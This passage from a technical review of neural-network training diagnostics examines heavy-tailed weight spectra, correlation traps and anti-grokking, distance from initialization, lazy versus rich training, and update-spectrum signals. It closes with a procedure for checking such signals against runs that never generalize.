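where the bars are averages over the batch. The factor *a* changes at every step. If it usually shrinks the weight but is sometimes larger than 1 in size, a run of such steps can make the weight very large. Over time, the probability that |*w*| exceeds *t* then falls as a power law, $t^{-\mu}$, with the exponent given by

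$$\mathbb{E}\,|a|^{\mu} = 1.$$

For example, if *a* is 2 with probability 0.2 and ½ otherwise, μ is 2, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × ¼ = 1. If the probability of doubling is only 0.1, μ rises to about 3.2 and the tail is lighter. Smaller batches make *a* vary more, which can produce heavier tails.

Large learning rates have a similar effect. Suppose *x*² never exceeds 4. At a learning rate of 0.5 or less, *a* lies between −1 and 1, so it can't amplify the weight. At 0.6, a batch with *x*² = 4 gives *a* = −1.4, which amplifies the weight. Hodgkinson and Mahoney extend the argument to momentum, Adam and nonlinear networks, under conditions on how the updates behave. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) also proves that heavy tails are not specific to deep learning.

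The theory concerns the distribution of the weights over repeated steps, and it has not been proved for the eigenvalues of a single weight matrix. The two are related in the simplest case. If a large matrix has independent entries whose tails have exponent μ, its eigenvalues have a tail exponent of

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\mu}{2}$$

for μ below 4, although Martin and Mahoney found large deviations in finite matrices once μ exceeds 2. A μ of 2 then gives an α of 2, the supposed ideal value, from noise alone.

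The batch-size experiment fits both accounts. Reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 makes the gradient much noisier, and it also improved generalization. An exponent that depends on the gradient noise would therefore track test accuracy in that experiment even if the tail had nothing to do with generalization.

*Generalization Bounds using Lower Tail Exponents in Stochastic Optimizers* (2021) fitted another exponent to the distances between the weights at successive training steps. This exponent changed steadily with the ratio of learning rate to batch size and also correlated with generalization error. Researchers already knew that this ratio can affect generalization, so the correlation doesn't show that the exponent adds any information beyond the ratio.

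The shuffling test partly separates the explanations. If noise had made individual weights very large, independently of one another, the tail would survive shuffling. Wilson and colleagues note that trained matrices often have heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries, which counts against this simple version of the noise explanation. But the noise in a batch acts on many weights at once, so it could also produce correlations that shuffling destroys.

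A cleaner test is to train on the full dataset at every step, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. This removes batch noise, so any heavy tail must have another cause. When batches are necessary, a difference in α should be read as a difference in generalization only if the models share the same batch size, learning rate and architecture.

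## Following the tail exponent and correlation traps through training

A change in α between two checkpoints of one training run is easier to interpret than a difference in α between finished models, because the architecture and training settings stay the same. Prakash and Martin tracked α and correlation traps through very long runs and found that test accuracy can fall long after grokking while training accuracy stays perfect, which they call anti-grokking.

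They first reported it in a workshop paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), and extended the work in February 2026. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, May 2026) added a third network and a test of which traps affect the network's outputs.

### Training far past the peak

The main network is an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained to classify 1,000 MNIST digits, 100 from each class. Prakash and Martin multiplied the default starting weights by 8, because large starting weights delay generalization. They used squared-error loss, 64-bit arithmetic and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0005 and no weight decay. The run lasted 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the training data.

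Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about one million, and then fell to about 50%. Chance for ten digits is 10%, although the February paper's abstract describes this as a fall back to chance.

The second network was a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm, trained on addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 40% before grokking, 97% around the peak and 68% during the collapse. The checkpoint examined most closely from the collapse got 60% of the test sums right, where guessing would get under 1%. The paper gives the transformer's architecture but not its learning rate or weight decay, so it is hard to say how its training differed from earlier grokking runs that kept their accuracy.

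Anti-grokking differs from ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues produced by shrinking the training set while using weight decay. Anti-grokking occurred in the MLP with an unchanged training set and no weight decay.

The third network, in the May paper, was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer. It learned single facts about 2,000 invented entities and had to combine pairs of these facts to answer new questions. After 1.5 million steps, its test accuracy had also risen and then dropped substantially.

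### What α did in each phase

The table gives α for the MLP without weight decay at 100,000, one million and 10 million steps, and for the transformer in the corresponding phases.

| Weights | Before grokking | Around peak accuracy | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MLP, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MLP, average of the two | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Transformer, average of eight matrices | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

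According to the theory behind WeightWatcher, a network generalizes best when α is 2 and overfits when α is lower. The MLP fits this only roughly, because its average α was 2.9 at peak accuracy. Prakash and Martin explain that the layers converge slowly on such a small dataset, and that traps have already appeared by the time α reaches 2.

They report that α dropped below 2 just after test accuracy had fallen significantly. In this run, α could therefore have confirmed the collapse but not predicted it, although they also describe it as an early warning.

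The transformer's average α of 2.02 at the peak matches the theory well, but four of its eight matrices were below 2, the lowest at 1.56. By the theory's scale, these four matrices were overfitted, even though the network got almost every test sum right.

During the collapse, the transformer's α rose instead of falling and ended up close to its value before grokking. α therefore can't distinguish a transformer that hasn't generalized yet from one that has stopped generalizing. The February paper says that α fell below 2 for some matrices in the collapse, but the lowest value it lists for that phase is 3.17. Prakash and Martin consider these fits unreliable because traps and near-zero eigenvalues distort the spectrum, and they recommend inspecting it by eye. If they are right, α is least reliable during the collapse, the phase it is supposed to detect.

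Traps can also lower α in the MLP. Suppose the fitted tail contains 50 eigenvalues and gives an α of 2.5. Adding seven outliers, each 10,000 times larger than the start of the tail, lowers α to about 1.6 by the standard formula. The low α and the traps may therefore have the same cause, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The value of 0.9 also depends on the fitting method. The standard formula adds a positive number to 1, so it always gives a value above 1. Getting a value below 1 requires a fit that sets an upper limit on the tail, and the result then depends on that limit.

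### When traps appeared

Correlation traps gave a much clearer signal. WeightWatcher found none in any layer before grokking or at the peak, but found some in every layer during the collapse.

| Weights | Before grokking | Around peak accuracy | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, first layer, no decay | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| MLP, second layer, no decay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MLP, first layer, decay 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
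| MLP, second layer, decay 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Transformer, average per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In the GPT-2-style network, traps appeared at about the time test loss reached its minimum, so they coincide with the start of the decline and give little advance warning of it.

Shuffling only moves the weights around, so a trap must come from their sizes or their average. The largest weight in magnitude in the MLP's first layer reached −14.8 during the collapse, while all the weights started between −0.29 and 0.29. That one weight contributes 14.8²/784 ≈ 0.28 to the largest eigenvalue. If the other weights were still about their starting size, the upper edge of the random bulk would be at about 0.06, so this weight alone would create a trap.

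The same calculation doesn't explain the trap in the second layer. That layer's largest weight in magnitude was −4.7, which contributes only about a quarter of what is needed to produce a trap. Several large weights in one column could make up the difference, and so could an average weight of about 0.05 instead of zero.

The decay runs show that traps can occur without a collapse in test accuracy. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak and then stayed nearly level, with α around 2. Both layers still had traps, and the second layer had as many as without decay. The first layer's count of 7.5 without decay has a standard deviation of 5.6, so some of those runs may have had about as many traps as the run with decay.

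Over a million steps at this learning rate, a weight decay of 0.01 shrinks the starting weights to 0.7% of their size. The two runs therefore already differed greatly at the peak, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of decay during the collapse.

Trap counts in small matrices need extra care. In a variant of the MLP run, WeightWatcher found an average of 5.5 traps in the output layer, which has only ten eigenvalues. The four or five that remain are hardly enough for a meaningful estimate of the random bulk.

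### Whether the traps cause the collapse

The collapsed MLP provides the best evidence that a trap affects behaviour. It classified most digits with scrambled pixels into a few classes, especially 5, and almost all random noise of matching brightness as a 5. When Prakash and Martin replaced a trap direction in the first layer with a random vector, this bias became much weaker. They also found that the layer's strongest input direction had changed from a smooth ring at the peak to something resembling a digit, which suggests that the layer had stored particular training images.

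For most traps, however, removal either lowered test accuracy further, often along with training accuracy, or made little difference. Removed traps also tended to return when training continued. Some traps therefore contain weights the network still needs, at least to fit its training data.

The May paper ranks traps without test data by replacing each trap with a random vector, feeding random inputs to both versions of the network, and measuring how much the output probabilities change. Traps that ranked higher also had larger effects on test error. But the paper calls a trap "harmful" if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction. The ranking therefore measures how much a trap influences the network, and a highly ranked trap may be helping.

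The transformer's collapse looks more like a correct rule buried under other signals than like forgetting, which is how Prakash and Martin describe it. They measured how much of the embedding's squared norm lay in the three frequencies that the network uses for addition, and found 28% before grokking, 89% at the peak and 12% during the collapse. Yet when they averaged the collapsed network's logits by distance from the correct answer, the correct answer still had the highest average. The strongest frequency in that average had 48 times as much power as at the peak, or about seven times the amplitude.

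The largest eigenvalue of the attention keys' correlation matrices also grew, from 1.3–2.2 at the peak to 94–124. Any explanation of the collapse has to account for this growth, which neither α nor the number of traps measures directly.

### The norm and other measures in the same runs

The weight norm kept rising through the collapse of the main MLP. Prakash and Martin repeated the experiment with the starting weights multiplied by 4 instead of 8, and gave averages over each phase:

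| Measure | Before grokking | Around peak accuracy | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| Weight norm | 17.5 | 16.8 | 27.6 |
| Average α | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |

The May paper concludes that the norm does not distinguish the phases by itself. That is true of grokking, when the norm changed by only 4%, but during the collapse the norm was about 65% higher than at the peak, so someone watching it in this run would have noticed a change. Correlation traps have the advantage of a natural baseline, because a random matrix should have none, whereas no particular norm marks a collapse.

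Prakash and Martin also compared three measures that Golechha had proposed for following grokking:

- Activation sparsity is the share of neuron activations below a threshold. It rose through most of training and had a similar value at peak accuracy and deep in the collapse.
- Absolute weight entropy summarizes how the sizes of the weights are spread. It did not clearly mark the start of the collapse.
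- Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the outputs change when 10% of the weights are set to zero. It stayed almost flat until some noise at the end.

The optimizer may have caused the late growth. Squared-error loss and an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ could have let the strongest directions keep growing, as in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, but Prakash and Martin did not vary epsilon. Mehendale and Chopra's network kept perfect test accuracy during this growth, so the growth alone would not explain the collapse. Continuing training from the peak checkpoint with a larger epsilon would show whether the traps still appear.

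Softmax rounding errors can't be responsible in the MLP, because its squared-error loss doesn't use a softmax. They could still be responsible in the GPT-2-style network, which was trained in mixed precision.

### α while the norm falls

Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, tracked α in a setting where the norm falls by design. Their optimizer first fits the training data without weight decay. It then switches to gradient descent with weight decay and a momentum of

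$$\beta = 1 - 2\sqrt{\eta\lambda},$$

where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. This value shrinks the unneeded weights as fast as possible without making them oscillate. In their theory, the time this takes is proportional to 1/√(ηλ) instead of 1/(ηλ), so with ηλ = 0.0001 it falls from about 10,000 steps to about 100.

On modular addition, Muscarnera and colleagues' optimizer reached 95% test accuracy within a fixed budget, while Adam, the best of the alternatives, reached 70%. During the second phase, α fell towards 2, which they interpret as complementary evidence that the network was becoming simpler.

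But weight decay can lower α even when the network learns nothing new. The earlier example was a matrix with ten learned directions of singular value 10 and 118 random ones of singular value 1. If the fit starts at the random part, α is 3.8. If the gradients keep the learned singular values at 10 while decay shrinks the rest, α falls to 2.4 when the random singular values reach 0.1, and to 2.1 when they reach 0.03. With more decay, α would fall below 2.

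In this example, the total norm falls by only about 5%, but α shows how much of the random initialization weight decay has removed. Effective rank measures this too. In the MLP without weight decay, α fell while the norm rose, so α does not simply follow the norm. In both cases, the strongest directions became larger relative to the rest.

Testing whether α gives any more information about generalization would require comparing runs with the same norm, weight decay and number of steps, some of which generalize and some of which don't. Muscarnera and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they tracked α only on modular addition. Their language-model runs would be a good place to start, because Adam sometimes reached a lower norm but a worse validation loss in those runs.

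### Independent tests

All three papers that report anti-grokking come from Prakash and Martin, and no other group appears to have replicated it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) discusses anti-grokking but notes that its own grokking runs stop well before that stage. The May paper reports that the phases and traps recur across random seeds, but it doesn't give accuracy or trap counts for each seed.

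The strongest criticism of α comes from Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They trained 100 MLPs with five hidden layers on MNIST. The networks reached 96.8% test accuracy, and the average α for each layer lay between 3.8 and 4.8. Good generalization therefore didn't require an α close to 2.

They then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. Resetting several of the middle layers often barely changed accuracy but moved α far outside the range of 2 to 6 that WeightWatcher classifies as healthy. When they instead gave a layer new random weights, some networks lost most of their accuracy but kept an α near 5. A small fraction of untrained layers also fell within the healthy range by chance. They report the same pattern for Pythia-1B, a language model whose starting weights are public.

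These experiments show that a network can have layers it hardly depends on, whose α is a poor guide to its performance. An average of α over all layers includes these, so it can move when nothing important has changed. But the experiments make changes that no optimizer would make, so they don't rule out using α to follow a single run. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested α much more thoroughly than traps, and nobody seems to have done a similar test of traps.

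### Low α in gpt-oss

Prakash and Martin also applied WeightWatcher to OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025. They found what they consider an unusual number of layers with α below 2 and suggested that this might harm the models' performance in unpredictable ways, but they did not measure performance. In the May paper they counted many traps in the same models and said that this could mean overfitting, but called the counts "screening evidence only".

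An α below 2 is weak evidence of overfitting, since half the matrices in their own transformer had α below 2 when it generalized best. *Emyx* (2026), which introduces a system for designing proteins, found α below 2 in 20–47% of the main layers in three protein generators, compared with 3–16% in models that predict protein structures. It notes that these figures can't establish a cause without controlled experiments.

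A low α can also mean different things in different models. *SETOL* reports that every layer of the language model Falcon-40b had an α between 2 and 6, while Llama-65b had many layers above 6 and a few below 2. It suggests that Llama's low layers were compensating for the high ones. We cannot tell from a single finished checkpoint whether a low α reflects overfitting, compensation or ordinary learning.

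Prakash and Martin's replacement test would be a useful next step for gpt-oss because it needs only the weights and random tokens. It would identify which traps influence the outputs. Replacing those traps and measuring accuracy on newly written questions would then show whether they help or harm the model.

Published α values for language models mostly come from finished models, and the GPT-2-style experiment measured traps but not α. Researchers could use Pythia's intermediate checkpoints to follow both through a real pretraining run and check whether either changes before performance on unseen text gets worse.

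## Measuring distance from initialization and the spectrum of weight updates

Norms, ranks and tail exponents describe a network at one checkpoint. Comparing checkpoints shows how far the weights have moved and in how many directions. Both quantities depend on weight decay and the optimizer as well as on learning.

### Distance, angle and accumulated update

The distance from initialization, introduced earlier, depends on the current norm, the starting norm and the angle φ between the current and starting weights:

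$$D_t^2 = \lVert W_t-W_0\rVert_F^2 = \lVert W_t\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_0\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\lVert W_t\rVert_F\,\lVert W_0\rVert_F\cos\varphi.$$

The cosine distance, 1 − cos φ, depends only on the angle φ between the initial and current weights. It is 0 if training has only rescaled the weights and 1 if the current weights are perpendicular to the initial ones. Small values understate the change, since a cosine distance of 0.005 corresponds to a rotation of 5.7 degrees.

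A researcher can compute either distance for one layer or for the whole network. Large layers dominate a whole-network distance, so it helps to divide each layer's distance by its starting norm. The accumulated update, $W_t - W_s$, is the change in the weights since a later checkpoint *s* rather than since initialization.

Suppose a matrix starts with a norm of 10, the learning rate is 0.001 and the weight decay is 1. In one run, only weight decay changes the matrix. In the other, gradients also build a learned part of norm 4, perpendicular to the starting weights, over the first 1,000 steps and then hold it constant.

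| Step | Norm, decay only | Distance, decay only | Norm, with learning | Distance, with learning | Cosine distance, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 0.68 |
| 4,000 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 0.95 |

The distance from initialization grows while the norm falls because decay shrinks the weights toward zero, which is 10 away from the starting point. At step 4,000 the two runs' distances differ by only 8%, although one matrix has learned something and the other is close to zero. The cosine distance separates the runs because it stays at 0 under decay alone. But in the run that learns, it triples between steps 1,000 and 4,000 while the learned part doesn't change.

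Subtracting what remains of the starting weights solves this problem:

$$W_t - (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,W_0.$$

In the example, this difference has a norm of 4 from step 1,000 onwards. If the learning rate varies, the factor becomes the product of 1 − ηλ over all steps so far. The accumulated update needs the same correction. Without it, the update accumulated between steps 2,000 and 4,000 has a norm of 1.2, all from decay.

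### Distance in generalization theory

Distance from initialization first drew attention because it might explain why very large networks don't overfit more than smaller ones. In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks of different widths, each with four hidden layers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance mostly stayed constant or shrank as the networks got wider, with at most a slight, logarithmic increase at very large widths.

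The ordinary norm can't be used for this because it is already larger in wider networks before training starts. With standard initialization, a square hidden matrix of width 100 has a norm of about 10, and one of width 10,000 has a norm of about 100. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that an untrained network's generalization error does not depend on width, although the product of its layers' squared norms does.

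They also found that the distance grew when they randomized more of the labels, so memorizing took more movement than learning a real pattern. With correct labels, the distance scaled between $m^{0.25}$ and $m^{0.4}$, where *m* is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data meant 1.8 to 2.5 times the distance.

For networks of *d* linear layers, they proved a bound on how well networks within distance *r* of their start can fit random labels. Leaving out constants, it is proportional to

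$$\frac{(r+1)^d}{\sqrt m}.$$

The bound does not depend on width, but if *r* grows as $m^{0.25}$, it does not shrink with more data as a useful bound should. It stays level for two layers and grows for three or more. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) listed as open questions why training keeps the distance small and whether a small distance is enough to explain generalization.

According to Thilak and colleagues, Soudry and colleagues proved that when gradient descent trains logistic regression on linearly separable classes, the weight norm grows as the logarithm of the number of steps. The distance from a fixed start therefore also grows logarithmically, so steps 1,000 to 1,000,000 add about as much distance as steps 1 to 1,000. In a random walk, the distance would instead grow about 32-fold between steps 1,000 and 1,000,000. Without weight decay, plotting the distance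 against both log *t* and √*t* helps distinguish steady growth in confidence from noise.

### Lazy and rich training

In grokking, the solution that generalizes may be the more distant one. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that some networks begin in a lazy regime, in which the weights move so little relative to their size that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the start:

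$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here θ is the vector of all the weights and *f* the network's output. Training then amounts to kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from the training examples, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity. That measure is the neural tangent kernel, the dot product of the output's gradients for two inputs:

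$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the kernel, so the network learns new features. Kumar and colleagues argue that a grokking network first fits its training data with its initial features and learns better ones after the training loss is already low. This requires three conditions:

- The main directions of the initial kernel don't match the labels. In modular addition, for example, nothing in the initial weights makes 3 + 10 similar to 6 + 7.
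- There is enough training data for the network to generalize eventually, but not so much that training and test loss fall together.
- The network starts in the lazy regime.

The scale of the initial weights largely determines whether the third condition holds. For example, the network *f* = *abx* multiplies its input by two weights and has a kernel proportional to *a*² + *b*². The table shows how far the weights must move to raise the multiplier *ab* by 1.

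| Start | Multiplier | Change in each weight | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* = 10 | 100 → 101 | 0.5% | 200 → 202 |
| *a* = *b* = 0.1 | 0.01 → 1.01 | 905% | 0.02 → 2.02 |
| *a* = *b* = 10, output divided by 100 | 1 → 2 | 41% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The first network learns its task with an almost unchanged kernel, while the second changes its kernel 101-fold. The third starts with the same weights as the first but isn't lazy, so the starting norm alone doesn't determine the regime. The regime depends on the size of the initial output relative to the change that the task requires.

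*Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models before complex ones, describes this as a weight-to-target ratio. Smaller initial weights, scaled-down outputs and larger targets all lower the ratio. The paper reports that Kumar and colleagues used such changes to remove the grokking delay. Their evidence comes from MNIST, one-layer transformers and networks that learn to imitate another network.

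Three measures can show the change from lazy to rich training. The simplest is the distance divided by the starting norm, which is 0.005 in the first row of the table and about 9 in the second. The next is the cosine similarity between the current and initial kernels, computed on a fixed set of inputs. The third is the alignment between the kernel and the labels,

$$A = \frac{y^{\top}Ky}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert y\rVert^2},$$

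where *y* lists the labels as numbers. The alignment is 1 when the kernel groups examples exactly by label. If each example resembles only itself, it is one over the square root of the number of examples, or 0.1 for 100 examples, so comparisons need the same number each time.

The kernel measures need gradients for individual examples, not just the weights. For 200 inputs and a network with 220,000 weights, storing the gradients of one output takes about 176 MB. Alignment with the training labels could rise because the network is memorizing them, so showing that it has learned useful features requires held-out labels.

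Weight decay makes distance from initialization a poor test of laziness. At the usual grokking settings, decay shrinks the starting weights by 22% in the first 250 steps, by which point Mehendale and Chopra's transformers had already fitted their training data. In a simple network, uniform shrinking mostly rescales the kernel, and rescaling does not change the cosine similarity between kernels.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyses two stages of grokking. Training first reaches the lazy solution quickly, and then the weights drift slowly towards the rich solution. Weight decay can be seen as triggering or speeding up this transition. The update accumulated from the memorization step onward covers only the second stage, so it suits this account better than the distance from step 0 does.

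### Angular distance across slingshots

Thilak and colleagues used cosine distance to test whether slingshots, the cycles of last-layer growth and loss spikes under Adam, move a network away from its initialization. They trained transformers on modular addition, multiplication and division and measured the last layer separately from all the earlier weights. The last layer turned away from its starting direction faster than the earlier weights did. The earlier weights moved far from their starting direction in the runs with slingshots, where Adam's epsilon was 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁷, but stayed close to it in the runs without slingshots, where epsilon was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴.

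The cosine distance suits this question because it ignores the last layer's growth in scale between spikes. However, a larger epsilon shortens Adam's late steps by itself, so a better comparison would keep epsilon fixed and remove the slingshots by computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic.

### The spectrum of recent updates

A distance doesn't show whether the weights moved along one line or in many directions. To find out, Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, takes the last *n* updates, each a vector δ of changes in all the tracked weights, and stacks them as the rows of a matrix *X*. The Gram matrix

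$$G = XX^{\top}, \qquad G_{ij} = \delta_i\cdot\delta_j,$$

contains the dot product of every pair of updates. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of *X*, so they show how strongly the updates use each independent direction. With ten updates the matrix is only 10 × 10, however many weights the network has.

Take three updates of a network with three weights: (4, 0, 0.4), (4, 1, −0.2) and (4, −1, −0.2). The eigenvalues of their Gram matrix are 48, 2 and 0.24. The updates mostly repeat one movement, with a weaker second direction and a very weak third. Xu follows the gap between the second and third eigenvalues, which is 1.76 here:

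$$g_{23} = \sigma_2^2 - \sigma_3^2.$$

If all three updates become ten times smaller but keep their directions, the gap shrinks 100-fold while the ratio σ₂/σ₃ stays at 2.9.

Saving every update of a large model would take too much space. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, projected the updates of a language model with 51 million parameters onto 100 random directions. For windows of ten updates, the projection changed σ₂/σ₃ by 7.4% on average and by up to 20%.

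### How much the gap narrows, and when

In a March paper on grokking, Xu trained two-layer transformers on four operations modulo 97 with weight decay 1 and three seeds per operation, tracking only the attention weights in windows of ten updates. The gap narrowed in all 12 of these runs but barely moved in most runs that did not grok.

| Operation | Grokking step | Narrowing of the gap by that step, per seed |
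|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2,500–3,100 | 16-fold, 23-fold, 110-fold |
| Subtraction | 3,300–3,700 | 22-fold, 28-fold, 55-fold |
| Multiplication | 2,600–3,000 | 27-fold, 32-fold, 86-fold |
| *x*² + *y*² | 2,000–2,500 | 15-fold, 16-fold, 52-fold |

The mean narrowing is 40-fold and the median is 28-fold. The narrowing varies so much between seeds of the same task that we can infer little about a particular run from its size.

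Xu concludes that the updates concentrate on a single direction as the network groks, but a narrowing gap between the second and third eigenvalues does not establish this. Updates that shrink 6.3-fold without changing direction would also narrow the gap 40-fold. Eigenvalues of 48, 2 and 2 have no gap between the second and third, although the updates use three directions. The first eigenvalue's share of the total would test the claim more directly.

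On the Dyck and SCAN tasks, the gap narrowed by factors of 4.5 to 50. Because few checkpoints preceded grokking, Xu used windows of only three updates for Dyck and five for SCAN.

These figures compare an early window with one at the grokking step, so they show that the gap had narrowed by then but not how long before grokking it narrowed. Xu's work on language models cites companion experiments in which the signal came 600 to 1,700 steps before generalization. Showing such a lead requires each window to end at the step it is labelled with. Ten updates saved 200 steps apart span 2,000 steps, so a window labelled by its first step would already contain updates from the transition.

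The April sequel, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026), reports the same range of 15 to 110 and the same mean of 40 for 12 grokking runs, but it describes windows of 20 updates and compares early values with values after grokking. It uses the same tasks and seeds, so the matching numbers probably come from the same measurements rather than a replication. It also reports that the principal directions of the displacement from initialization, computed from the whole path instead of a window, formed during memorization and sharpened at grokking.

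### Window length

Xu found that in language models, whether the update spectrum appears to lead or follow the validation loss depends on the window length. The table gives the lag at which the loss correlates most strongly with a ratio of neighbouring singular values. Checkpoints are 200 steps apart.

| Model | Updates per window | Which changes first | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters | 10 | loss, by 1 checkpoint | −0.74 |
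| 51 million parameters | 15 | loss, by 2 checkpoints | −0.09 |
| 51 million parameters | 20 | ratio, by 1 checkpoint | −0.55 |
| 51 million parameters | 25 | ratio, by 4 checkpoints | −0.15 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 10 | loss, by 1 checkpoint | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 20 | neither | 0.80 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 30 | ratio, by 2 checkpoints | 0.88 |

Xu attributes the reversal to longer windows covering more of the training history, but averaging over more of the past should delay a signal. Xu labels each window by its first update, so a longer window also includes later updates, and this alone could make the ratio seem to lead. Labelling windows by their last update would show whether this explains the reversal.

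The correlations are also computed from little data. The smaller model's run has 50 updates, so there are only 26 windows of length 25, and neighbouring windows share 24 updates. For GPT-2, the ratio with the strongest correlation was σ₃/σ₄ for the shortest window and σ₁/σ₂ for the others. Choosing the ratio before looking at the loss would be safer.

Within a short window, an update direction's stability can also be a poor guide to its effect on test loss. For a model trained on several arithmetic tasks, Xu predicted how much each update direction contributed to a change in test loss. Weighting the directions by their stability made the predictions worse in windows of 10 or 20 updates and better in windows of 30 or 40. In that model, 30 updates span 6,000 steps, which is longer than many entire grokking runs.

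### Momentum and other optimizer effects

Momentum makes consecutive updates similar. With β₁ = 0.9 and gradients that are pure noise, two updates *k* steps apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ. In a window of ten single-step updates, the largest eigenvalue accounts for about 73% of the total, compared with 10% without momentum. This effect almost disappears if the rows are differences between checkpoints 200 steps apart, because neighbouring rows then have a correlation of about 0.02. The number of steps between saved checkpoints therefore matters as much as the number of rows.

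When Xu lowered Adam's other averaging constant, β₂, from 0.99 to 0, the leading direction's share of the variance fell from 68.8% to 52.5%. In the 51-million-parameter language model, the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values occurred one position earlier under Muon than under AdamW. A difference in update spectra between runs with different optimizers therefore doesn't show that the networks learned different things.

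### One-directional updates without a transition

Several ordinary processes produce updates that lie almost along one line, so a Gram matrix with one dominant eigenvalue isn't specific to grokking:

- **Weight decay.** Each decay step points from the current weights towards zero. If the gradients are small, successive steps have nearly the same direction.
- **Growing confidence.** After memorization without weight decay, updates to the output layer can mostly enlarge it along its existing direction, as Prieto and colleagues found.
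- **Lazy training.** With a fixed kernel, the training errors shrink smoothly. Over a window too short for the errors to change much, the updates are nearly identical, and Xu derives a Gram matrix of rank one.
- **Memorization.** In runs without weight decay, the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values early in training averaged 2.58, compared with 1.40 in runs with decay. Xu attributes this to closely aligned gradients while the network memorizes its examples.

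A change in the data or the learning rate can also alter the spectrum. When Xu switched GPT-2 from one collection of web text to another, σ₃/σ₄ dropped within 200 to 400 steps. But the learning-rate schedule changed at the same step, so the new text may not be the cause.

Xu moved the grokked networks slightly along each leading direction to see which inputs were most affected. For addition, the effect of each of the three leading directions varied most strongly at one frequency of the sum, either 25 or 26. That frequency held 16–40% of the power, compared with 2% if the power were spread evenly. The next two directions reached 12–18%, so the difference between them and the leading three is only partial. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated on a single frequency than the weaker ones.

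These directions come from checkpoints after grokking, when the network already used such frequencies to compute its answers. Repeating the test on windows that start after memorization and end before test accuracy begins to rise would show whether the updates were already building the generalizing solution.

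## Checking a signal against runs that never generalize

A weight statistic that changes in every network that groks may change the same way in networks that only memorize, in which case it is useless as a sign of grokking. Checking this requires comparison runs that differ from the grokking runs in a known way, and eventually experiments that change the statistic directly.

### The procedure

Each step rules out a different explanation:

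1. Choose the matrix, the formula, the smoothing and the thresholds on some of the seeds, then apply them unchanged to new seeds and other tasks. This rules out a measure that fits only the runs that suggested it.
2. In each run, subtract the grokking step from the step at which the statistic changes. If the difference stays similar while the grokking step varies widely, the change doesn't just follow memorization or the number of steps.
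3. Train networks that memorize without generalizing under the same weight decay, and compare them with grokking networks at the same step. This rules out regularization and training time.
4. Train networks on random labels. There is no rule to learn, so any change there comes from fitting the data.
5. Train networks that generalize without weight decay. If the statistic changes there too, decay isn't its only cause. If it doesn't, generalization doesn't need the change.
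6. Change the statistic directly and check whether the grokking step moves. Compare the result with a run that gets the same treatment but keeps the statistic as it was. Only this step tests for a cause.

Mehendale and Chopra followed most of this procedure. They ran nine significance tests on new seeds and tasks and reported all of them. If none of the effects were real, nine independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 37% of the time. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.56%. Eight results passed. The other, a narrowing of the accuracy-based count on addition modulo 113, did not pass, with a p-value of 1.3%.

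Brief fluctuations can distort a measured lead or lag. In three of the transformer runs, test accuracy briefly reached 10% as early as step 500. These early crossings raised the mean time between reaching 10% and the start of the fall in rank to 3,095 steps, compared with a median of 1,750. Requiring several consecutive evaluations above the threshold would avoid the problem.

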